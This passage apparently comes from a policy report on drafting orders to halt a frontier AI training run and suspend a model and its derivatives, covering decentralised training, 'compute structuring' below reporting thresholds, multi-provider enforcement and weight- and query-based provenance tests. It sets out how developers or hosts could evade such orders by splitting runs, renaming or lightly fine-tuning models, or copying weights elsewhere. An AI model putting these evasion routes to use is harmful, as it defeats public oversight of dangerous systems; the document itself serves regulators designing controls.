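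The invented model is more than 80 times as large as that one, so the result doesn't prove that the method would work for it. But the trend is clear enough that a drafter should not define a run by its network speed. The draft treaty described earlier counts chips together if they share more than 25 gigabits a second of bandwidth, a test that the chips in Google's four regions might not meet. The treaty's alternative wording, chips "networked to work together", would still cover them.

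### Training over the open internet

The same methods let strangers train a model together. Prime Intellect, a startup, coordinated INTELLECT-1 in 2024, and Nous Research followed with Consilience 40B on its Psyche network. Both runs accepted only approved participants. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run, which *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes as the largest of its kind.

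The table also includes two later runs. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that training on single GPUs around the world reached about 65 percent of the speed of an equivalent data-centre setup. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes a community network that combines home GPUs, cloud machines and hardware from small operators. The compute figures come from the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | FLOP |
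|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved; up to 14 nodes with 112 H100s | 6×10²² |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved | 2.9×10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Open; at least 70 | 4.8×10²³ |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | Single GPUs in many places | 7×10²⁰ |
| Pluralis-13B | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | Home, cloud and marketplace machines | 5×10²¹ |

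Orion-100B has the most parameters but used only about 1/700 of Covenant-72B's compute. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* says the model's developer stopped the run after roughly two days because of the cost.

Covenant-72B is an example of such a run. Each participant had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. It trained a full copy of the model for 20 minutes at a time, then sent only the 64 most important values out of every 4,096, each compressed to 2 bits. This made the updates more than 146 times smaller, and an exchange took about 70 seconds over an ordinary internet connection. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B. That is a real achievement for an open network, although Llama 2 dates from 2023.

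In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI still thought decentralised runs were unlikely to catch up this decade, because nobody had shown how such a network would gather enough hardware.

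The invented run is about 210 times the size of Covenant-72B. If internet runs kept growing 20-fold a year from March 2026, one would reach 10²⁶ FLOP around the start of 2028. The two later runs in the table don't follow that trend, although both were partly technical tests. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan for a far larger run on the network that produced Covenant-72B. The same network later produced dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which has only 10 billion parameters.

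A community is more likely to improve an existing model than to train a dangerous one from nothing. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes to refine a downloaded 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. Machines generating attempts can work with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so slow connections matter less. Kryś and colleagues also consider this later stage of training especially suited to scattered machines. This is another reason for an order to cover more than pre-training.

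### What happens when one participant stops

An earlier calculation started from the assumption that the invented developer's engineers could rearrange the job after losing P1. With Decoupled DiLoCo, they might have very little to rearrange. The software would handle P1's withdrawal like a hardware failure, and P2 and the developer's own cluster would keep training without a pause. Google tested this kind of loss in a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. A run split into eight groups was training 99 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for ordinary training that could not continue on fewer chips.

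An open network can also replace participants it loses. In the Covenant-72B training run, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, but only 16.9 had theirs used, so a spare was usually available when someone dropped out. An order that removed one participant would barely slow such a run, and removing five might slow it only until others joined to collect the rewards.

Officials may not know whom to remove. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants from identifiers on Bittensor, the cryptocurrency network that coordinated the run. Those identifiers can change owners, so the true number could be higher. Pluralis trained another model, with 7.5 billion parameters, on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world. Serving an order on each owner would be impractical, and many would be outside the government's jurisdiction.

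In the invented run, the owners are known, but each owner's total understates the size of the run. P1 supplies 5.0×10²⁵ FLOP, P2 3.3×10²⁵ and the developer's cluster 1.7×10²⁵. If a law required a provider to report any customer that used 10²⁶ FLOP on its machines, no provider would have to report this run, although the whole run reaches 10²⁶. Kryś and colleagues call deliberately splitting a run to stay below such a threshold "compute structuring". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares it to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks.

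A developer may divide a run among providers because no single company has 60,000 accelerators free, so the split is not evidence of bad intent. The order should therefore apply to every part of the run, whatever the reason for dividing it.

### Adding up the reports

A government can find the total by adding up reports from several providers. Suppose every provider must report any customer that could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. An average co-tenant at P1, with 350 accelerators, would use 4.5×10²³ FLOP in that time at the invented run's speed per accelerator, so P1 would not report it. P1 and P2 would both report the developer. To keep every share below the threshold without slowing the run, the developer would have to split it among about 78 providers, and each added provider would make training in separate groups technically harder.

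The providers' reports alone would still wrongly place the run below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, because P1 and P2 together supply 8.3×10²⁵ FLOP. The total reaches the threshold only if the developer also reports its own cluster. A reporting rule must therefore cover companies that train on their own hardware as well as those that rent it out.

Providers should also report a large rental when they sign the contract, since they already know about it then, and update the figure if the customer rents more. A report at the end of each month would arrive on day 30 at the earliest, when more than three quarters of the run is complete.

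The agency also has to recognise the same customer in both reports, which requires the company numbers and ownership records that a designation uses. Even a perfect match shows only that one customer has a lot of computing power. That customer might be serving a popular chatbot from P1 and training several small models at P2, so the agency would still have to find out what it was running.

Kryś and colleagues suggest that officials might detect a divided run from network records, which show how much data a group of machines exchanges and which addresses it contacts, but they think this would be difficult unless providers share information. INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only about every 38 minutes, and a developer could make the pattern less regular. The records are more useful once officials suspect a particular run. For example, P1 could tell them that the developer's accelerators regularly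 send data to P2, and the government would then know to deliver its next order there.

Reports should go to the agency, not to rival providers. P2 does not need to know how many chips its competitor rents to the developer, and customers would have good reason to object if it found out.

### Delivering the order to everyone at once

Only the developer knows every site, but an order sent only to the developer would depend on its honesty. Approaching the providers one by one gives the developer time to react. Suppose P1 stops on day 20, and P2 and the developer receive their orders two days later. In the meantime, P2 and the developer perform another 2.6×10²⁴ FLOP, less than 3 percent of the run. The loss of secrecy matters more than this extra computation, because each of the three sites holds a complete copy of the unfinished model, and a 10-gigabit connection can copy its weights elsewhere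 in 27 minutes.

Officials should therefore deliver the order to all three at the same time. The Pricewert order is a small precedent, since it covered both data centres and upstream internet providers.

If P1 and P2 receive the order simultaneously but wait for the developer's list of accelerators, the developer will control when they stop. They should instead withdraw every accelerator the developer rents and, once officials have checked the list, return any that the run was not using. The invented developer would lose no unrelated work, because all 50,000 of its rented accelerators belong to the run. Another developer might lose a few hours of unrelated work, which seems acceptable in order to stop the run everywhere at once.

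Court challenges can again lead to different outcomes for different parts of the run. If P2 persuades a judge to pause the order against it while P1 complies, the run continues on P2's machines. A statute could send every challenge to the same court, which would then see how an exception for one provider affects the whole run.

A third provider may also turn up after the order takes effect. Officials can deliver a copy to that provider within hours if the original order covers anyone who supplies the run. Without that wording, they would need a new order each time.

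### Naming the coordinator

In a run with thousands of participants, officials would do better to look for whoever combines the updates. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of centralisation that most networks still have. A single server may combine the copies of the model, or an organisation may tell each machine what to do. As of July 2025, every training network still had at least one of the two.

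Anyone could join the Covenant-72B training run, but it still relied on shared services. A validator scored the updates and chose which ones to use, while participants exchanged them through Cloudflare's storage service. An order to the validator's operator or to Cloudflare could have interrupted the run without identifying any participants.

BlockEden.xyz reports that Covenant AI, the team behind the model, later left the network, and that the network continued under a new name. An order that named only Covenant AI would have become useless the day the team left. The order should describe its target by function, such as "anyone who selects, combines or distributes updates for this run", so that it also applies to a successor.

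Stopping the coordinator may also leave the machines running. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the groups never wait for the syncer, so each could keep training its own copy after the syncer stopped. A small participant's copy would improve slowly, but P1 could still make substantial progress with its 30,000 accelerators. In the invented case, the order must therefore stop the machines as well as the syncer.

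If participants exchanged updates directly, with no validator or shared storage, the network would have no coordinator for an order to name. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this would leave a regulator with no single point of control. It also discusses Mueller's argument that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general.

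Mueller's argument is strong for small runs but much weaker for a run of the invented size, which would need 7,500 participants with eight accelerators each. By Epoch AI's extrapolation, that many separate groups would also need nearly six times as much computing to produce an equally good model. Anyone who wants a model of that size soon will probably use a few large clusters, which officials can find. But as decentralised networks grow, a government will have to accept that no order can reach some smaller runs.

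### Participants abroad

Suppose P2 is in another country and ignores the order. P1 and the developer's own cluster stop on day 20, and P2's 20,000 accelerators continue alone. The run still finishes, but the remaining work takes 56 days instead of 19.

If P2's parent company has its headquarters in the government's own country, the government can send the order to the parent. Otherwise the other government has to act, but even a slow response could make a difference. If it took two weeks to stop P2, the run would gain only another 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP and would be about 64 percent complete.

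A modest agreement between states might therefore be enough for runs like this one. Each government would name an office that can be reached at any hour, and would pause a specified run for 72 hours when another member asked. It would then decide under its own law whether to extend the pause. A country that suspected its rivals of using these requests to slow down its companies would want evidence first and might refuse. A temporary pause is easier to agree to than an automatic duty to enforce foreign orders, but it does nothing about a country that wants the run to succeed.

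### A clause for the three sites

The clause below assumes that P1, P2 and the developer are all within the government's jurisdiction. "The run" has the meaning set out in the compute clause, so neither provider has to calculate the total:

"Officials must deliver this order to the developer, P1 and P2 at 17:30 on 1 March. By 18:00 the developer must stop the run at every site and stop combining or distributing its updates. Also by 18:00, P1 and P2 must each withdraw every accelerator that the developer rents from it, without waiting for the developer or each other. Each addressee must comply, however small its share of the run.

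By 20:00 the developer must give the Secretary a list of every accelerator, site and supplier that the run has used, including those abroad. P1 and P2 must report how many accelerators they withdrew and which outside addresses those accelerators exchanged the most data with during the previous 30 days. They may return an accelerator to the developer once the Secretary confirms that the run did not use it.

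"Nobody who receives a copy of this order may supply accelerators to the run, or select, combine or distribute its updates. The Secretary may deliver a copy to any other person who does any of these things. If a court pauses this order for one addressee, the others must still comply."

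## Deciding which copies and altered versions of a model are covered

An order against the training run does not affect the invented developer's earlier model, which is already in use. To suspend that model, a drafter has to define it and decide how much somebody can change it before it becomes a different model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no objective threshold exists. The drafter therefore has to choose a test that suits the order's purpose of keeping people from using a dangerous ability.

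### Five tests of sameness

| Test | A case it catches | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | Every version sold under that name | The same model under a customer's brand |
| Version label | The release that officials tested | An update with a new number |
| Exact weights | A renamed copy of the file | A copy with one weight changed |
| Descent from the weights | A fine-tune under a new name | A new model trained on the old one's answers |
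| Similar behaviour | That new model, if it answers alike | A fine-tune that keeps the dangerous ability but has changed in most other ways |

A name is a weak way to identify a model because whoever runs the model chooses what to call it. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two opposite deceptions. One operator fine-tunes a licensed model and passes it off as an unrelated one. Another fine-tunes an open model to produce illegal content and claims to be serving the unmodified original. An order that relied on names would miss the first operator's model, and it might suspend the original open model for content that only the second operator's altered copy produces.

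A licence could make names more informative. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that anyone who publishes a model built from an open model or its outputs should begin the new model's name with the original's. This would help officials find honest developers, but someone evading an order would ignore the rule.

Version labels are more precise, and one would have made clear which Mythos models the June letter covered. But CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that AI systems change frequently, so an order that names only one version may be out of date within weeks.

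A model's weights are its most exact description. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (US House of Representatives, 2026) begins its definition of an AI model with the set of parameters. If an order identified a model only by its parameters, a host could change one out of billions and argue that it was running a different model.

Defining coverage by descent avoids this problem. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models shared online, counts a model as derived if its makers took another model's weights and trained, compressed or merged them. It does not count models that share only an architecture or code. An order should make the same exception, because unrelated developers often use the same published design.

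Pacchiardi and colleagues instead measure behaviour, in two ways. The first scores each model's abilities and adds up the differences:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + … + |Cₙ − Cₙ′|

C is the original's score for an ability and C′ is the altered model's. If the altered model scores one level higher on one ability and the same on the rest, d is 1. The second method gives both models the same multiple-choice questions and corrects their agreement for chance:

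κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the models agree 80 percent of the time and would agree 60 percent of the time by chance, κ is 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first method for general-purpose models because it detects broad changes. But a suspension order may concern one narrow ability, such as breaking into computers, and that ability could change a great deal while barely affecting the total.

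Behaviour alone is also too broad to define the target. Eight other models could complete Amazon's exploit task, so an order against "any model that can do this" would have covered unrelated products from several companies. A better order would cover only models descended from the target model. Officials could then test how those models behave to decide which to release from the order.

### From an exact copy to a distilled model

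The order should cover an exact copy of the model wherever it runs. Changing the file format or moving the model to different chips can leave its answers unchanged, and giving it new instructions or tools does not change its weights. A host should not be able to escape the order by doing any of these things.

An order should also cover compressed copies. Compression changes the weights and most likely makes the model somewhat worse, but it lets many more people run it. Suppose the invented developer's smaller public model has 30 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 60 gigabytes. At 4 bits it takes up only 15, which fits on a good home graphics card.

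A light fine-tune is almost as cheap. Training this model on 100 million more tokens takes 1.8×10¹⁹ FLOP, or ten hours on one of the invented accelerators, which costs $20 at $2 an hour. An order that exempted fine-tunes would be very easy to evade. The order also has to cover adapters, small files of adjustments that people share separately from the original weights. Because an adapter contains none of those weights, a definition limited to "copies" might miss it, even though it is useless without the original.

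Heavy further training is a harder case, because much of the finished model's ability may come from the later work. Suppose the developer trained the smaller model on 10 trillion tokens, using 1.8×10²⁴ FLOP. Further training with a third as much compute, 6×10²³ FLOP, would cost about $670,000. That is a lot for a hobbyist but little for a company that wants to escape an order, and the extra training may leave the dangerous ability intact. Further training should remove a model from the order only if a test shows that the dangerous ability is gone.

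Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. If each merger averages the current model equally with a new one, the original's share falls to about 3 percent after five mergers. No percentage is an obvious cutoff, so here too the order should cover the merged model until somebody tests it.

Distillation differs from all of these because the new model inherits no weights. If the developer trained its smaller model from scratch on the larger one's answers, an order against the larger model and its descendants would not cover the smaller one, so the drafter should name both.

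An order that covered everybody's distilled models would be too broad, because a popular model's answers spread across the web and other developers may train on them without knowing it. Officials can name a distilled model separately if it turns out to be dangerous.

### Lines in existing laws and bills

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), somebody who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign is that the modification took more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

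If the modifier cannot determine or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. The invented smaller model is below 10²⁵ FLOP, so its fallback threshold would probably be 3.3×10²² FLOP. This is one eighteenth of the threshold for a modifier who knows or can estimate the original compute, so the rule is much stricter for one who can't.

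Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) reports that earlier working documents also applied the one-third threshold to the original provider's own changes. The final version treats a model changed by its original provider as the same model, which is better for a suspension order. The Commission's broad view of a model might even include a smaller version that the developer itself distilled.

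But the one-third rule determines who must document a modified model and, for the most powerful models, manage its risks. It does not determine which versions a suspension should cover, and a fine-tune far below the one-third threshold can still be dangerous. The EU scheme has gaps even for its own purpose. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) criticises the AI Act for not making clear what counts as a model or how much change creates a new one.

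California's vetoed bill, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), came closer to what an order needs. Its "covered model derivative" included:

- an unmodified copy
- a copy with changes other than fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10²⁵ operations
- a copy combined with other software

A fine-tune that used more than 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million counted as a separate covered model, and whoever made it took on a developer's duties.

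Read literally, the third item applies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which buys about 9×10²⁴ operations at $2 per accelerator-hour. At that price, the definition would include fine-tunes costing between $10 million and $33 million but leave out one costing $20. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this. A court might have used the fourth item to bring some cheap fine-tunes back in, but a drafter should not rely on that.

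SB 1047 also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which covered only the derivatives they controlled. This limit was realistic, but it meant that a shutdown would not stop copies controlled by others.

The newer American bills do little to clarify which copies and altered versions are covered. The U.S. House of Representatives bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, does not define derivatives, and it exempts anyone who operates or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The bill also leaves unclear whether a $20 fine-tune of a $100 million model counts as a system "developed" with $100 million of computing. The Secretary could settle this by rule, since the bill directs the Secretary to consider how developers make weights available.

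Other bills address distillation by targeting those who copy the models. The US Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026) concerns large-scale distillation of closed American models. A House proposal would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models and consider sanctions against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) objects that one such bill, H.R. 8283, relies too heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service, which vary, change often and forbid much harmless conduct. If a suspension order borrowed this definition, which models were illegal would depend on the original developer's terms of service.

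### When the weights are public

Nobody can recall published weights, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For a suspension, the most useful chokepoints are model-sharing hubs, such as Hugging Face, and cloud companies.

A hub can stop downloads, shut off any copy it runs for visitors, and warn the people who uploaded derivatives. It can find many derivatives because their pages often list the model they came from. It cannot delete a file from somebody's laptop, and it may not recognise a derivative whose maker hid its origin.

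A cloud company can remove a model from its own catalogue within minutes. But if a customer rents ordinary machines and loads the weights itself, the company would have to ask which model is running or test the model to find out.

An order can also name a class of conduct, so that nobody has to find every copy of a model first. For example, the bill described in SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* would ban federal agencies from using Chinese AI, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism. The ban would apply to a known set of agencies, which the government can audit.

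Wider bans were discussed in Washington in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 (Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026)). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that procurement bans were possible but a complete ban on China's open models was not (CNBC report, reposted on Slashdot). By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation (CTB with Zhou Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026)).

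Chan is right that no order can remove every copy, but how much this matters depends on the danger. If the worry is a service that lets large numbers of people automate fraud, closing the large hosts removes most of the danger. But an order against hosts comes too late if one person with one copy could help cause an epidemic.

### Innocent users and free speech

Most people who run a derivative have done nothing wrong. Ofonagoro reports in *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* that nearly 200 American startups urged the government not to ban Chinese open-weight models, warning of higher costs and less competition. If an order covered derivatives, a clinic that uses a fine-tune of the invented model to translate patient letters would lose its software because of an ability the clinic has never used.

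An order can reasonably leave private use alone and concentrate on people who offer the model to others. The clinic's copy could do harm if somebody stole it, but so could every other downloaded copy, and making the clinic stop using its copy does little about those.

In the United States, publishers of weights would also invoke the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for weights because people can hardly read them, but researchers do study weights and share results by publishing altered versions.

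*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more helpful to a government. Another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. By that reasoning, an order is more likely to survive in court if it restricts supplying a working model and leaves people free to describe and criticise it. A ban on downloads is still the part of the order most open to legal challenge, so it should be brief and come with a quick hearing.

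### The 400 fine-tunes

The status of the 400 known fine-tunes would depend heavily on which legal text an order borrowed its threshold from. Under the EU's one-third threshold for a new model, a fine-tuner would need 3.3 trillion tokens to create one, so all 400 would probably still count as the original. Under the literal wording of SB 1047, all 400 would probably fall outside the definition of a derivative, because none cost $10 million.

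Testing the fine-tunes is affordable. Suppose a machine with eight accelerators takes half a day to check one fine-tune for the dangerous ability. Twenty of these machines could check all 400 in ten days, for about $77,000 at $2 per accelerator-hour. The government should pay, since few hobbyists could run a convincing test. Somebody might restore the ability to a model that passed for another $20, but the restored model would be a new derivative, so the order would cover it.

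The definition and the duties that go with it might read:

"A 'covered model' is the model the developer released on 3 February, the smaller model whose weights are identified in Annex A, or any model made from the weights of either by copying, compression, further training or merging. This applies whatever the model is called and however many steps separate it from the original. A file of adjustments for use with a covered model is also covered. A model that only shares a covered model's design, or that was trained on its answers, is not covered unless the Secretary names it in Annex B and gives reasons."

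From 18:00 on 1 March, nobody who knows of this order may run a covered model for others or supply its weights. Hubs must stop downloads of every covered model they can identify, but must keep the files. An organisation that was using a fine-tune of the smaller model before 1 March may keep using it, if only its own staff have access and they do not use it for the activities in Annex C.

By 11 March the Secretary must test the 400 fine-tunes in Annex D, starting with the most widely used, and release each one that lacks the ability described in Annex C. Anyone may request a test of another altered model, and the Secretary must decide within ten days. The ban on supplying weights ends on 15 March unless a court extends it after hearing from the hubs and publishers. Anyone may publish research about a covered model, as long as they do not supply its weights.

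## Testing whether a hosted model is the one named

If an order bans running any model made from the developer's weights, whatever its name, a host can still claim that its model is a different one. The host may believe this, because its supplier may have hidden the model's origin. How well officials can check this claim depends on whether they can examine the model's files or only send questions to the service.

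### With the model's files

The simplest check uses a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash formula, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Annex A of the order could list the hashes of the smaller public model's files, and a hub could automatically compare every upload with the list. A match shows that the uploaded file is identical to a listed one, because nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

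A hash mismatch proves very little, because changing one of the smaller model's 480 billion bits changes about half the bits of the hash. Anyone who compresses the model, fine-tunes it for $20 or saves it in another format gets a new hash.

Comparing the weights themselves avoids this problem, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. A method called HuRef treats the weights as one long arrow, whose direction barely moves during fine-tuning. For two models with weights a and b, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

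cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if the models are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, compared a compressed copy of Mistral 7B with the original and got 0.998. The copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

Their tool combines this measure with three others. It reads only a sample of the weights, so checking a 15-gigabyte model takes about two minutes on a laptop. In a trial of 15 real models against 8 possible parents, it found all 13 true pairs and flagged none of the 107 unrelated ones. That is encouraging, but 107 pairs are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A test that wrongly flags 2.8 percent of unrelated pairs would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none out of 107.

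Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test that states how likely a coincidence is. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculating elements whose numbering is arbitrary. Two models trained separately have no reason to develop similar units in the same positions, whereas fine-tuning leaves the units where they were. The test works as follows:

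1. Take the same layer from both models and list the weights of each hidden unit.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every unit in one model and every unit in the other.
3. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Measure how closely the pairs follow the original numbering, with unit 1 matched to unit 1 and so on. Convert the result to a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this closely.
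5. Repeat this for every layer and combine the p-values.

The researchers tried the test on 21 public models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values of practically zero, while unrelated pairs had ordinary values such as 0.36. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of its ancestor's original total.

The p-value is exact only if nobody has deliberately rearranged the model's internals. A second version of the test handles rearrangement and different architectures, and it still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. Its output behaved like a p-value in experiments, but there is no mathematical guarantee that it always will.

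Neither version of the test can tell whether one model was built from the other or both were built from a third. If the developer had built its smaller model on somebody else's open model, every other fine-tune of that open model would match too. Officials would then also have to test the suspect model against the open model. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes a method that aims to separate models with a shared base from those that only belong to the same series.

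Officials can also run both models on the same inputs and compare their activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces. *REEF* (2024) introduced a well-known method of this kind, which Bin Adil and Aamir say resists alterations to a model better than any other published method, but running both models requires GPUs. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) takes a related approach and reports that derived models stay close to their source's pattern of computation, while models from other families follow different patterns.

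Comparing weights does not detect distilled models. That suits the order against the smaller model, which leaves them out unless the Secretary names them.

### With questions only

A host that serves a model online may refuse to hand over the model's files. The developer may have marked the model in advance by training it to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. *ImF* (2025) mentions one such scheme, Chain & Hash, which uses cryptography to choose the secret. The right reply would be strong evidence that the hosted model is the one named, but a developer can't add a mark to copies already downloaded, so this method doesn't help with the invented smaller model.

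Other tests look for similarities that nobody planted. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models. They count how often the possible parent and each control give the same next token as the suspect. The test identifies the suspect as a descendant only if the possible parent matches it significantly more often than every control does.

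On more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the true relationships, and 90 to 95 percent of the relationships it reported were real. With more prompts, it found more derivatives, but more of the relationships it reported were false because it began to detect similarities that had other causes. The controls mattered even more than the number of prompts. When the test used only four random controls on the more varied of two collections, fewer than 10 percent of the relationships it reported were real.

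One of the best methods of 2026 looks at a model's mistakes. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, reason that many models share correct answers, but an unusual wrong answer is more revealing. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the original model 3,000 multiple-choice questions, each with its options in four different orders.
2. Keep the questions on which it consistently prefers the same wrong answer and an unrelated model usually does not.
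3. Give the best 40 of these to the suspect, again in four orders.
4. Count how many of the 160 replies repeat the original's mistake.

The test covered 56 public models from seven lineages, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. The related models included fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies. With the threshold set to allow at most 1 percent false alarms, the method detected 87.8 percent of the related pairs. In a second trial, which varied the hosts' instructions and settings, it detected 93.5 percent.

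At the same false alarm rate, Nikolić and colleagues' test and the method from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) each found only 19.4 percent of the related pairs in the first trial. Both did especially badly when the original model received plain prompts and the suspect model received chat-formatted ones. Zhang and colleagues did not test their own method against a host trying to evade it, and they warn against using it as the sole basis for enforcement.

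*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests a model's provenance using the order of the training data. Language models predict text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, and traces of this difference survive fine-tuning. The tester takes passages from the developer's training records, measures how well the suspect model predicts each one, and checks whether it predicts passages from later in the training order better. If the developer shuffled its data, as most do, an unrelated model could show this pattern only by chance, so the p-value is exact.

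Of 41 fine-tunes, 35 gave a p-value of at most one in 100 million. In the three weakest cases, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model. Extensive further training also weakened the signal. After one model was trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, it took 256 million tokens of queries to get a p-value below one in 10,000, compared with 5 million or fewer for the ordinary fine-tunes.

The main obstacle is that only the developer has the training records. An order could require the developer to run the test or to disclose part of the data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the sequence of the Wikipedia articles. They also tried the harder case, where the tester has only text that somebody has published. The version that used less compute needed several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most social media accounts provide.

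Model equality testing addresses the narrower question of whether a service behaves exactly like a particular reference model. In Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024), the tester collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both the service and the reference model, then uses a formula to compare the answers position by position. If answers from different sources differ significantly more than answers from the same source, the tester concludes that the service is not running the reference model as published.

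In simulations, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting compression or watermarking. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 services from nine companies offering Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose services passed, though Gao and colleagues say none of the companies knew the results before publication.

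The equality test treats a compressed or fine-tuned copy as a different model, so a host could fail the test against the suspended model and still be running a derivative of it. The test is more useful for checking a host's claims. If a host claims to have switched to a permitted model, officials can compare its answers with that model's. If it hands over model files, they can run the files and check that the live service gives the same range of answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to three unofficial resellers, cautions that passing does not certify that a service is faithful.

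### Two million models and 400 derivatives

Searching a whole hub produces many more false matches than screening a cloud company's customers does. Suppose a hub hosts 2,000,000 models, of which 400 derive from the invented smaller model. A test that detects 99 percent of derivatives flags 396 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 1,999,600 models, that adds 19,996 false matches. Only 396 of the 20,392 matches, about 2 percent, are correct.

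The same calculation for other tests gives:

| Test | Detection | False alarms | Correct hits | Wrong hits | Share of hits that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical test | 99% | 1% | 396 | 19,996 | 2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 87.8% | 1% | 351 | 19,996 | 1.7% |
| Two hypothetical tests with unrelated errors, both positive | 98% | 0.01% | 392 | 200 | 66% |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues, p-value of at most one in 100 million | 85% | 0.000001% | 341 | 0.02 | Nearly 100% |

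The third row overstates how well two tests work together if both compare answers, because the same lookalike model may fool both. A query test followed by a comparison of weights would be better.

Nikolić and colleagues' figure of at least 90 percent correct claims would not hold on the hub either, because derivatives made up 383 of the 531 models in the larger of their collections but make up one in 5,000 on the hub.

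The last row shows why an exact p-value is useful. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises most existing methods for relying on experimentally chosen thresholds without statistical guarantees. A sample of 672 unrelated pairs is too small to establish a false alarm rate of one in a million. An exact test can support such a claim if its assumptions hold, though at that level a false alarm is more likely to come from a clerical error, such as testing the wrong file, than from coincidence.

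Officials searching a public hub can read the model files. At two minutes per model, 300 ordinary computers could scan all 2,000,000 in a little over nine days. Officials could then run the test by Zhu and colleagues on the models the scan flagged. They need query tests mainly for services that keep their files private, and in those cases they will often suspect a particular host. If an employee's report has already put the probability that a host is running the banned model at 50 percent, a positive result from the hypothetical test raises it to 99 percent.

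### Records of where a model came from

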